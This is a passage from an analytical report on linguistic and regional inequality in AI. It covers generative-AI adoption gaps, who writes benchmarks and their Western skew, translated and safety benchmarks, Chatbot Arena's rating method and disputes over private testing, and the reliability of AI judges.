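Occhini and colleagues conclude that the inequality has grown since 2020 and suggest that it reinforces itself, because languages with existing digital resources attract more investment. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained an average of 4.15. The absolute gap has clearly grown, but the paper doesn't give a Gini coefficient for each year, so it is harder to tell whether relative inequality has grown too.

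The claim that an early lead in models causes later investment is weaker still. In the study's data, a language's digital resources and its speakers' wealth, education and internet access each help to predict how many models it has. But the study compares languages at one point in time, so it cannot establish cause. For example, a government that supports a language may increase both its text and its models.

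### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
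|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and the absolute gap did grow by 2.8 points. But use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed. These figures give little sign that the North's lead is speeding up its growth relative to the South's.

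Much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South comes from unequal internet access rather than language. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing each group's AI use in early 2026 by its internet access gives about 31% and 23%, which reduces the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. Language could explain part of the remaining gap, but so could prices, digital skills and the kinds of jobs people do.

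The estimates depend on some large assumptions. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit AI services, scales it by how many people have computers, and then adds an allowance for phones. To calculate that allowance, Microsoft assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use.

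Suppose 10% of a country's people use AI on a computer, and phones carry 1.5 times as much internet traffic as computers. Microsoft would estimate that 15% use AI on phones, subtract 1.5 percentage points for people who do both, and get 23.5%. If only 10% used AI on phones, the true figure would be 19%. This probably makes the Global South's figures less certain, since many people there have only a phone. Microsoft also has limited data on Russia, Iran and, in part, China.

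### Separating language from poverty

Misra, Zamir and their co-authors, who also work at Microsoft, tried to isolate the effect of language on AI use. They classified each country by its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The low-resource countries are also poorer on average, so the researchers adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age. They also gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled the low-resource group.

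After these adjustments, use was 2.1 percentage points lower in low-resource-language countries, equal to about 21% of their 10% usage rate. The 95% confidence interval for that 21% figure runs from 4% to 38%, so the effect could be minor or very large. If the 2.1-point estimate is correct, language explains less than a fifth of the raw 11.4-point gap.

Four estimation methods put the shortfall between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the four intervals barely include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries, so a few unusual countries could change the result.

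Sorting whole countries by language is also crude. Angola counts as high-resource because its official language is Portuguese, although many Angolans speak other languages at home. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo also count as high-resource. Benin counts as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, even though French is the official language of both. Misclassifying countries like Angola puts places with little AI use into the comparison group, which probably makes the language effect look smaller than it is. The researchers report similar or larger effects when they classified countries in other ways.

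They found no significant widening between 2024 and 2025. The estimated shortfall rose from 1.2 points to 2.1, but a direct test put the change at 0.08 points, with an interval from -1.21 to 2.00. The interval includes a change as large as the whole language effect, so one year of data cannot rule out a growing or a shrinking gap.

### Better Japanese and more users in Japan

If models' poor ability in a language holds back use, improving it should increase use, and Microsoft offers Japan as an example. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, and GPT-4o later scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. Use of AI in Japan then rose by 3.4 percentage points in early 2026, while the world average rose by 1.5. According to IT之家, use in Japan rose by another 2.2 points in the second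 quarter, to 24.7%.

Use also surged in South Korea, growing by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. By the second quarter of 2026, use had reached 40.6%, compared with 33.0% in the United States.

The timing suggests that language had an effect, but other things changed at the same time. Microsoft mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI services in Japan, and its chart marks the launch of an image generator that people could enjoy in any language. AI use also grew by more than 30% between June 2025 and early 2026 in Thailand, Mongolia and Laos, whose main languages are not among the 14 in the multilingual test that Microsoft cites as evidence of improvement. Part of that growth reflects a low starting point. Thailand's share was still only 13.4% in the second quarter, according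 to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

Japan is also a poor guide to what would happen in Malawi. Misra and colleagues classify Japanese as a high-resource language, and most Japanese people already had computers, internet access and enough money for a subscription. Even if a model became fluent in Chichewa, Malawi's main language, people without an internet connection still couldn't use it.

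### Switching to English

People can sometimes switch to another language when a model handles theirs badly. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024. The share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally larger than the estimated share of the population who know English in Asia and Africa, and generally smaller in Europe and the Americas.

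This pattern matches the models' abilities at the time. On one test, 15 models averaged 65% in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41% in five African languages. Languages with scores below about 65% appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages were almost absent. Among languages that scored higher, use rose with the score.

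The apparent threshold at 65% may partly result from how the researchers chose users, because they took at most 250 from each country. If 25,000 people in the sample wrote mainly in English, a language spoken in only one country could have at most about a hundredth as many users, however good the models were. The cap does not affect the comparison between English use and English knowledge within each country.

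Another weakness of that comparison is that early chatbot users are more likely than their neighbours to be students or office workers, who often know English. Schoolwork was the most common use in two thirds of the countries and especially common in poor ones. A student in Uganda whose lessons are in English may ask for help in English even if the chatbot is excellent in Luganda. Daepp and Slaughter do not claim that weak models caused the switch. Models have also improved since 2024.

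People who know English well can avoid much of the problem by switching to it, since they get better answers and may pay for fewer tokens. Switching doesn't help a farmer who speaks only Hausa, and it can hide demand from developers. If 1,000 Hausa speakers use a chatbot and 900 of them write in English, the developer gets Hausa conversations from only 100 of them. It may conclude that few people want a chatbot in Hausa, and if it trains on users' conversations, it gets little Hausa data.

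### Does use lead to better data?

Of the steps in the loop, the last, from more conversations to a better model, has the least evidence. Occhini and colleagues compare amounts of text and models, Microsoft's researchers compare countries, and Daepp and Slaughter compare languages. None of them follows one language over time to see whether the model improved as use grew. A direct test would take two languages with similar amounts of text but different numbers of chatbot users, and measure whether the next version of the model improved more in the language with more users.

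Japan's experience suggests that a model can perform well in a language without a large base of users. In the first half of 2025 the country ranked only 56th in the world for AI use, yet GPT-5 performed as well in Japanese as in English when it came out that August. AI use in Japan grew afterwards. Skills that carry over from English, a better tokenizer or more text bought by the developer can all improve a model's performance in a language before its speakers adopt the model.

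Languages with very little text may be in a different position. If people don't use a model until it is reasonably good, small improvements below that point bring in no new users and therefore no new data. A larger improvement could attract users, who would then start to contribute data. In that case, a government or company might have to pay for data only until the model was good enough to attract users, but it would have to start paying before any users had shown demand.

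## Who writes the benchmarks and what they contain

A government or company needs a benchmark in Hausa or Chichewa to know when models have become good enough in that language. The benchmark's writers can unintentionally make choices that favour one country's knowledge.

### How a benchmark is built

Benchmark writers choose a skill to measure and a type of question to represent it. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, measures whether models get facts right. Each of its 4,326 short questions must have a single, indisputable answer that does not change over time. This rule makes scoring easy, but it suits facts in written records better than facts that people pass on by word of mouth or still argue about. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) gives the example of Sonsón, a town in Colombia. A question can ask for the town's official founding date, but the place's earlier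 history does not fit the format.

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 popular tests. Half of the teams had hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 13 had started from web material, often Wikipedia. People who write questions from English Wikipedia will mostly ask about the people and places it covers well. Teams may then keep only the hard questions. OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 did poorly on them, so which questions counted as hard depended on what those two models had learned.

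Then the team decides which answers count as correct. An annotator's nationality may affect whether they find a joke offensive or a reply polite, though it makes no difference to the answer to a sum. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) found that only 8 of 51 multilingual benchmarks report where their annotators came from or anything else about their background. For the other 43, nobody outside the team can tell whose judgement the answers reflect.

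Scoring can also add bias. Under the common "exact match" rule, an answer counts only if it is identical to the stored one. If the stored answer is "İstanbul" and a model answers in Turkish "İstanbul'da" ("in Istanbul"), it gets no credit. English adds few endings to its words, so English answers have this problem less often. An AI judge can accept both forms, but Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that such judges often disagree with people about answers in low-resource languages and about cultural questions.

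### Three countries and 83% of the tests

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) is the fullest study of who writes benchmarks. Of the 248 benchmarks in a public registry, it covers the 134 with an openly available paper, code and data. Researchers in the United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of those 134. Because China is one of the three, benchmark production, like model production, is not simply dominated by the West.

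They also measured influence, which they call authority. A benchmark's authority is

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars),

where stars are the bookmarks that programmers give a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each benchmark's authority is divided equally among the institutions that worked on it, and an institution's total is the sum of its shares. With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 5,000 stars has an authority of 9.0, so two institutions that wrote it together would get 4.5 each. One with 10 citations and no stars has 2.4. Because the logarithm shrinks large differences, an institution cannot get far ahead with one famous test. It needs a share in many.

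Of the 424 institutions, the top one holds 31% of all authority and the top three hold nearly half. The Gini coefficient is 0.89, the same as if 11% of institutions had equal shares and the rest had none. Model building is less concentrated, with the most prolific developer having made about 17% of the models in a matching dataset.

These figures are less exact than they look. Cebrian and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each paper's title and year and asked it for each author's institution and country. If the model has no information about an author, it may guess a famous university or company, which would exaggerate the concentration. One of the study's robustness checks starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.675 instead of 0.89. The registry also favours well-documented projects in English, so it probably misses local tests.

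*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contained tests in languages other than English. The papers came from 148 countries, and the five largest producers (China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) accounted for at least 40% of the work. Only China's share grew steadily, from 10.4% to 16.4%. Researchers in many countries write tests, but the best-known tests come from a few countries. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the benchmarks most often used on leaderboards are all in English.

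Developers have good reason to share a few tests, because a ministry choosing between ten models cannot compare them if each developer reports results on its own test. Cebrian and colleagues argue that common tests have become more useful as more organisations build models and publish less about how they work. However, developers work on whatever the common tests measure and may neglect the rest. A good new test in Amharic also has little influence until developers start reporting scores on it.

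The data do not show concentration among benchmarks growing. The best estimate is that it fell by about 14% a year, but the margin of error includes no change. Popular tests could still attract more users because they are popular, which would make the concentration self-reinforcing.

Cebrian and colleagues used a simulation to explore what could spread influence more widely. Evaluators arrive one at a time. Each publishes a new test with a small probability, and otherwise picks an existing one with a probability proportional to

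*A*^1.5 × exp(−*βO*).

*A* is the test's authority, *O* measures how overused it is, and *β* sets how much evaluators dislike overused tests. If two tests are equally overused and one has twice the authority, evaluators are 2.8 times as likely to pick it. When almost nobody published new tests, one test accounted for nearly all use. Use became much less concentrated once at least one evaluator in 10,000 published a new test, while raising *β* made little difference.

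This result needs an independent check. Each run had 10,000 evaluators, so at that rate it would include only about one new test. Under the formula, before any penalty for overuse, evaluators are about 30,000 times as likely to pick a test with an authority of 1,000 as a new test with an authority of 1. The new test therefore seems unlikely to gain enough users to matter.

### What the questions ask about

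MMLU is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, and many developers use translations of it to measure models' ability in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. They marked a question as culturally sensitive if answering it correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

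They marked 28% of the questions. Of those that depended on a region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of those that depended on a culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, and about three quarters of these required knowledge of the United States. One question asks which statement about voting behaviour in the United States is false. Another, about economics, calls a small family business a "Mom & Pop", an American expression that a reader elsewhere might not know.

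A question about American voters is fair in a test of American politics, but it becomes a problem when a developer reports the total score as a measure of how much a model knows in Yoruba. The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight, so the share in the full test may differ because some subjects have more questions than others.

Singh and colleagues tested whether these questions change how models rank. They ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the models moved a total of 7.3 places in the average language on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others. The first figure is only about half a place per model, although some models moved further. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the sensitive questions in Chinese and four other languages. Those questions come mostly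 from the humanities and social sciences, so it may have fallen because it is better at science, or because it knows less about the United States than its rivals do.

MMLU is not unusual. Kraft and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to look up the people, places and events in the questions and answers of 20 of the 30 tests they studied. They found skews by gender, religion and location in encyclopedic, everyday-knowledge and academic tests. No team that built a test had set out to make it more representative, and only one reported taking any steps to do so. All but one of the 30 tests were only in English, and the other, XQuAD, is an English test translated into ten languages.

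Counting countries can also make a test look broader than it is. SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the total. But Zahra and colleagues found that 128 of these are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. They traced the 117 to one contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%. Learning those founding dates alone could raise a model's score on the Global South questions by up to 32 percentage points.

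Some of the audit's other conclusions are weaker. Zahra and colleagues say that every SimpleQA question requires English-language sources. About 99% of the links given as sources lead to English pages, but every question got a middle score on the audit's own scale, which means that non-English sources exist. Two people also scored a sample of 52 questions on six kinds of cultural bias, and on two of the six they agreed less often than chance would predict.

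### How an average hides a weakness

Suppose a test has 900 questions about Western subjects and 100 about the rest of the world.

| | 900 Western questions | 100 other questions | All 1,000 questions | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions on Western subjects and 100 on other subjects. Model A scores 5 percentage points higher than model B on the Western questions and 30 points lower on the others. A still ranks first, with 860 correct answers to B's 845, and would do so whenever Western questions outnumber the others by more than six to one. With 800 Western questions and 200 others, B would win by 84% to 82%.

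About one in 12 SimpleQA questions is about the Global South, so a large weakness on those questions would barely lower a model's total score. Giving the two groups of questions equal weight would not suit everyone either, because a school in Boston and one in Lagos may reasonably prefer different models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing separate scores for culturally sensitive questions and the rest, which lets readers choose their own weights.

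### What translation repairs and what it leaves

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to get one in another language. Every language then has the same questions, so a drop from 90% in English to 60% in Swahili can't come from harder subject matter. But it may come from a bad translation, which makes a model look weak when the question is confusing. For *Global MMLU*, Singh and colleagues translated MMLU into 41 languages. They started with Google Translate, then used professional translations where they existed and had native speakers correct others, which took 7,565 edits. Sixteen of the languages still rely on machine translation alone.

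Translating the question about American voters into Yoruba does not change its subject, even if the translation is perfect. *Global MMLU* keeps all the original questions and adds none about other cultures, although its labels let users separate the culturally sensitive questions from the rest.

Contamination also carries over to translated benchmarks. If a model saw the English questions and answers during training, it may score higher on the translated version as well. Software that looks for leaked test questions usually searches for matching text, so it can miss a leak when the questions have been translated.

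Estimates of how common translated tests are differ, mainly because researchers count different things. Wu and colleagues find that 61.4% of multilingual benchmarks use original material, while Uppadhyay and colleagues find that 56% of the items they counted are translated from English. Uppadhyay and colleagues count each language version of a dataset separately. If one English test is translated into 40 languages and ten local tests cover one language each, 10 of the 11 tests are original, but 40 of the 50 versions are translations.

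Wu and colleagues tested whether questions originally written in a language evaluate models better than translated ones. They ranked 30 models on several benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In Chinese, a human translation of MMLU matched the Chatbot Arena ranking only slightly better than a machine translation did, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.47. The correlation was much higher, at 0.68, for CMMLU, which consists of questions from real Chinese exams.

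This comparison covers one language, and Arena's users are not typical of people who use AI. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a collection that Arena's operators published in 2023. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, though it is the language of about 26% of the world's internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, and there was one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Most of the collection's users were early adopters, and the language mix may have changed since.

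Reliance on translation is also a Western problem. Uppadhyay and colleagues find that tests for Europe and East Asia depend on it most, while sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material, thanks to African researchers and others who built tests from scratch. Some European teams now do the same. Vintar and colleagues describe ITALIC, a set of 10,000 questions from Italian public exams, and a Slovenian test of implied meaning whose makers rewrote some English examples completely. Such tests show more about a model's Italian or Slovenian, but their scores cannot be compared directly.

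### Whether mathematics and coding are neutral

Mathematics seems free of these problems because its answers are the same in every country, and the audits partly support this. Singh and colleagues' annotators found only 30 culturally sensitive questions among 950 in science, technology and mathematics. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) examined the mistakes that a large Qwen model made on competition problems in 11 languages. Most of the mistakes, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai, came from faulty reasoning rather than from misreading the question.

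A neutral question can still be a poor test of language. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models almost always reasoned in English, even when they answered in another language. Across six versions of three open-weight models, rankings on the translated problems closely matched rankings on a similar English test (a correlation of 0.94) but had almost no relation to rankings based on users' votes (−0.09).

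Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 between scores on translated mathematics tests and users' votes. Their 30 models probably differed much more in overall ability, and a much stronger model tends to be better at both mathematics and conversation. Skorobogat and colleagues chose six models for their similar strength, which makes differences between the two skills easier to see, but a correlation across so few models is very imprecise. A mathematics score may therefore help a buyer rule out models that are weak in French or Japanese, but it may not help much in choosing between two strong ones.

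Takase and Honda question more directly whether these tests are neutral. Developers usually write the problems in English and then translate them, so English or Western concepts can remain. For instance, a problem about how many quarters make three dollars requires knowing that a quarter is 25 cents.

Whether a benchmark tests mathematics may matter more than how its questions are worded. A mathematics benchmark can reward a developer for training mostly on English even if none of its questions are biased, as Takase and Honda's Japanese results suggested.

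Coding tests are similar. Whether a program works doesn't depend on where its author lives, but a test with English instructions cannot measure whether a model can follow a shopkeeper's request in Hausa for a program to track mobile payments. Coding makes up about 1% of the tests that Uppadhyay and colleagues found for the languages with the least digital text.

### Safety tests

Safety benchmarks check whether a model gives dangerous advice or helps people do harm. Most languages have few or none. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 datasets across 219 languages and found only about 25 combinations of a safety dataset and a language, nearly all in languages with plenty of digital text. The ten languages with the most resources typically have tests for 14 kinds of task, while 160 languages with few resources have tests for one to three. A developer who calls a model safe in one of those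 160 languages is usually relying on tests in other languages.

Translating the existing safety tests would fill only part of this gap, because laws and taboos differ between countries. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from local hazards in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. The dataset has 6,448 prompts in eight languages. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, and the two are a problem only when they appear together.

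In one example, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks, "Should I gift this?" In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral", so answering yes could offend the recipient. That answer is safe but culturally inappropriate, and the benchmark scores these two qualities separately. In another example, a traveller asks about packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most countries but illegal to bring into Singapore. An answer based only on the usual rule could get the user into legal trouble.

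Local experts thought of the hazards and wrote most prompts in English, using fixed templates such as "Should I...?". Native speakers then translated them. The templates make countries easier to compare, but people rarely talk that way. The Korean team also rewrote some prompts with local vocabulary and realistic social situations.

Parrish and colleagues tried the prompts on three open-weight models. On a scale from 0 (no unsafe answers) to 1 (all answers unsafe), the smallest model scored 0.17 on Indian prompts in English and 0.55 on the same kind of prompts in Tamil. The other two showed no such consistent gap. Across the three models, 1.7% of answers to the Indian prompts in English were badly ungrammatical, compared with 29% in Hindi and Tamil.

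These results are preliminary, largely because AI judges did the scoring. On the models that gave few bad answers, the judges missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters had found. If 30 of a model's 1,000 answers are unsafe, a judge that misses two thirds of them finds only 10, so the model's unsafe rate appears to be 1% instead of 3%. Parrish and colleagues recommend using the judges to flag cases for people to review, not to replace human raters.

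The human ratings have gaps too. Raters from the same country agreed only moderately in India, Pakistan and Taiwan, so a single "correct" answer can hide disagreement within a country. All the Hindi and Tamil raters in India were Hindu. In Singapore, the raters came from the Malay and Tamil communities, and none came from the Chinese majority.

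## How rankings and AI judges feed back into development

Developers train towards the scores that customers, investors and officials notice, so a test can influence how the next model is built. Meta went unusually far in April 2025, when it entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version reportedly performed worse (Deshmukh, 2026, *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*).

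Companies then repeat the scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the site, now called Arena, when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The Japanese bank MUFG reprinted Arena's top 40 in its *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) and concluded that the United States and China effectively have a duopoly. Businesses also pay Arena for detailed analyses of models, and its website lists the best performers at each price. This suggests that buyers want scores, but it doesn't show how often a ranking decides what they buy.

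When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares users' conversations with the developer to help improve the model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

### From votes to a rating

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also apply to sports. Each AI model has a strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The published score is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant, so only the differences between scores matter.

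If A wins 60 of its first 100 votes against B, its estimated strength is 60/40 = 1.5 times B's, and it leads by 70 points. If B then wins 55 of the next 100, A has 105 wins to B's 95, so the ratio falls to 1.1 and the lead to 17 points. With many models, Arena fits all the scores to all the votes together. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

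Models with similar scores can differ greatly in price. In a snapshot from September 2026 or later, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506 and GLM-5.3-flash, an open-weight Chinese model, 1475. The 31-point gap means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 54% of the time. Arena listed Claude at $40 per million tokens and GLM at $0.21. Chance can also affect a gap this small, since a score based on 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, typically has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

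### Private tests and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models appeared less often than closed rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 anonymous models from Meta on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard between January and March 2025, 10 from Google and none from a university. A developer could test many versions privately and publish only the one that scored best. In a test of how much luck could contribute, two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

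LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the highest of many scores benefits from this noise. The dispute is about how large the benefit is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations and depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. For 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, the formula above gives about 14 points, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the gain comes only from luck.

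Versions that really differ could produce a larger and more lasting gain. LMArena considers this a benefit because the developer has found the model people like best. It helps a hospital or school only if voters like what that institution needs.

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all prompts on LMArena and Google 19.2%. Closed models received 61.4%, open-weight models 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

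LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. A high score therefore brought a developer more data, which could raise its next score. To test whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 English prompts from Arena users.

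| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of exam questions, fell slightly. LMArena points out that an AI judge picked the winners, so the experiment does not show that human voters would respond as strongly. If they did, the leaders' extra data would raise their rankings without making their models more capable in general. The feedback has not kept one company on top. In MUFG's July rankings, the leader was OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, all American companies.

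Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private test | Only the developer sees the results; once the model is public, its score is marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no fixed limit |
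| Remove equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for every public model, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | Public list since June 2025 |

In April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. A later version no longer mentions this but still allows adjustments for the sake of "overall user experience".

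Arena now also earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Developers and other businesses were buying its evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Payment has not been shown to affect scores, and Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data so that outsiders can check.

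### Whose languages and tasks the votes represent

Arena's voters use English less than they did in the 2023 conversations that Zahra and colleagues audited. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers April to July 2025 and reports more than 100 languages, with English making up slightly more than half of the data.

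The pattern is similar among ChatGPT's users, over half of whom mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. But the mix of other languages differs. The largest on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, while Russian alone made up 15.7% of Arena's prompts in December 2024.

Developers have little reason to improve their models in languages that get few votes. If 0.1% of votes are on Hausa conversations, a developer that raises its model's win rate in Hausa from 30% to 70% raises its overall win rate by 0.04 percentage points. That adds about 0.3 points to the model's leaderboard score, while winning another 1% of the English votes would add about 3.5. Arena publishes separate rankings for some languages, but a developer that advertises its overall rank gains almost nothing from the work on Hausa.

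The prompts also favour some subjects over others. In the 2025 data, 26% involved coding and 7% mathematics. Singh and colleagues say the users lean towards software developers, and cite an analysis of 33,000 conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. In November 2025 Arena added rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A clinic in Accra can now look up how models rank on medical questions, but those questions still come from whoever uses the site.

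### Grading by AI judges

Collecting human votes takes time, so developers often use an AI judge instead. The judge is an ordinary language model that reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer according to written instructions. Grading 500 questions costs only $12 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices if the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each question.

On ArenaHard, the set of 500 English prompts in the training experiment, AI judges' rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings from human votes. This supports using a judge to rank models in English, but it does not show that the judge can grade a Hausa answer. A judge can also rank models correctly overall while getting many individual answers wrong. In Parrish and colleagues' Asian safety tests, for example, the judges missed most of the violations by the safer models.

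The choice of judge can change a result even when the answers stay the same. Arena uses a language model to sort users' prompts into categories. In 2025 it compared two candidates for this task, Meta's Llama 3 70B and China's DeepSeek-V3, against reference labels from four large models, three of them American. A prompt belonged to a category if at least two of the four models assigned it there.

| Category | Llama's agreement with the reference | DeepSeek's agreement |
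|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Following instructions | 85.6% | 92.9% |
| Hard prompts | 73.0% | 77.0% |

After Arena switched to DeepSeek for labeling prompts, the share in the "following instructions" category dropped, largely because DeepSeek applied the label more strictly. The reference labels also came from models, so high agreement with them means that a candidate labels prompts as other models do, but people might label them differently.

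An AI judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Arena has found a related effect in human votes. In May 2026 it reported that a model had an advantage when another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation, and it added a correction to its formula. Google's Gemini models had also declined less in longer conversations when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. These results concern how well a model continues text from a related model, so they do not prove that AI judges favour related models. But even a small preference would matter, because raising a model's win rate from 50% to 55% would add 35 points to its rating, more than Claude Fable 5's lead over GLM-5.3-flash.

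If the standard judge is a closed American model, developers elsewhere need good scores from a model they cannot inspect and may be unable to use. Anthropic does not serve China, so a laboratory in Shanghai could not officially check Claude's scores. Any test that relied on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped for nearly three weeks because of the June 2026 order.

Branford and Kraft describe an older example of this dependence. Many researchers measure toxic language with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on Perspective API, Google's automated text-scoring service. The service is due to close, and nobody will then be able to repeat the measurements exactly. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy. Arena's choice of DeepSeek shows that such a judge can be good enough for some work and need not be American.

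### An injustice without a culprit

Branford and Kraft argue that choices like these can add up to an injustice even when each is reasonable. In a hypothetical case, a researcher in Kampala builds a model for Luganda. Reviewers ask for its score on a well-known English test to compare it with other models. A company with a limited data budget buys text that will raise its own model's score on the same test. A ministry then chooses the model with the highest score. Nobody intends to harm Luganda speakers, yet they get a worse model, and the researcher's work looks unimportant.

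The philosopher Iris Marion Young called harm of this kind structural injustice. Branford and Kraft find four of her forms of oppression in benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve shared scores, but large companies gain most of the profit and prestige.
- **Marginalisation:** the field overlooks people who cannot afford to compete or who work on something the tests do not measure.
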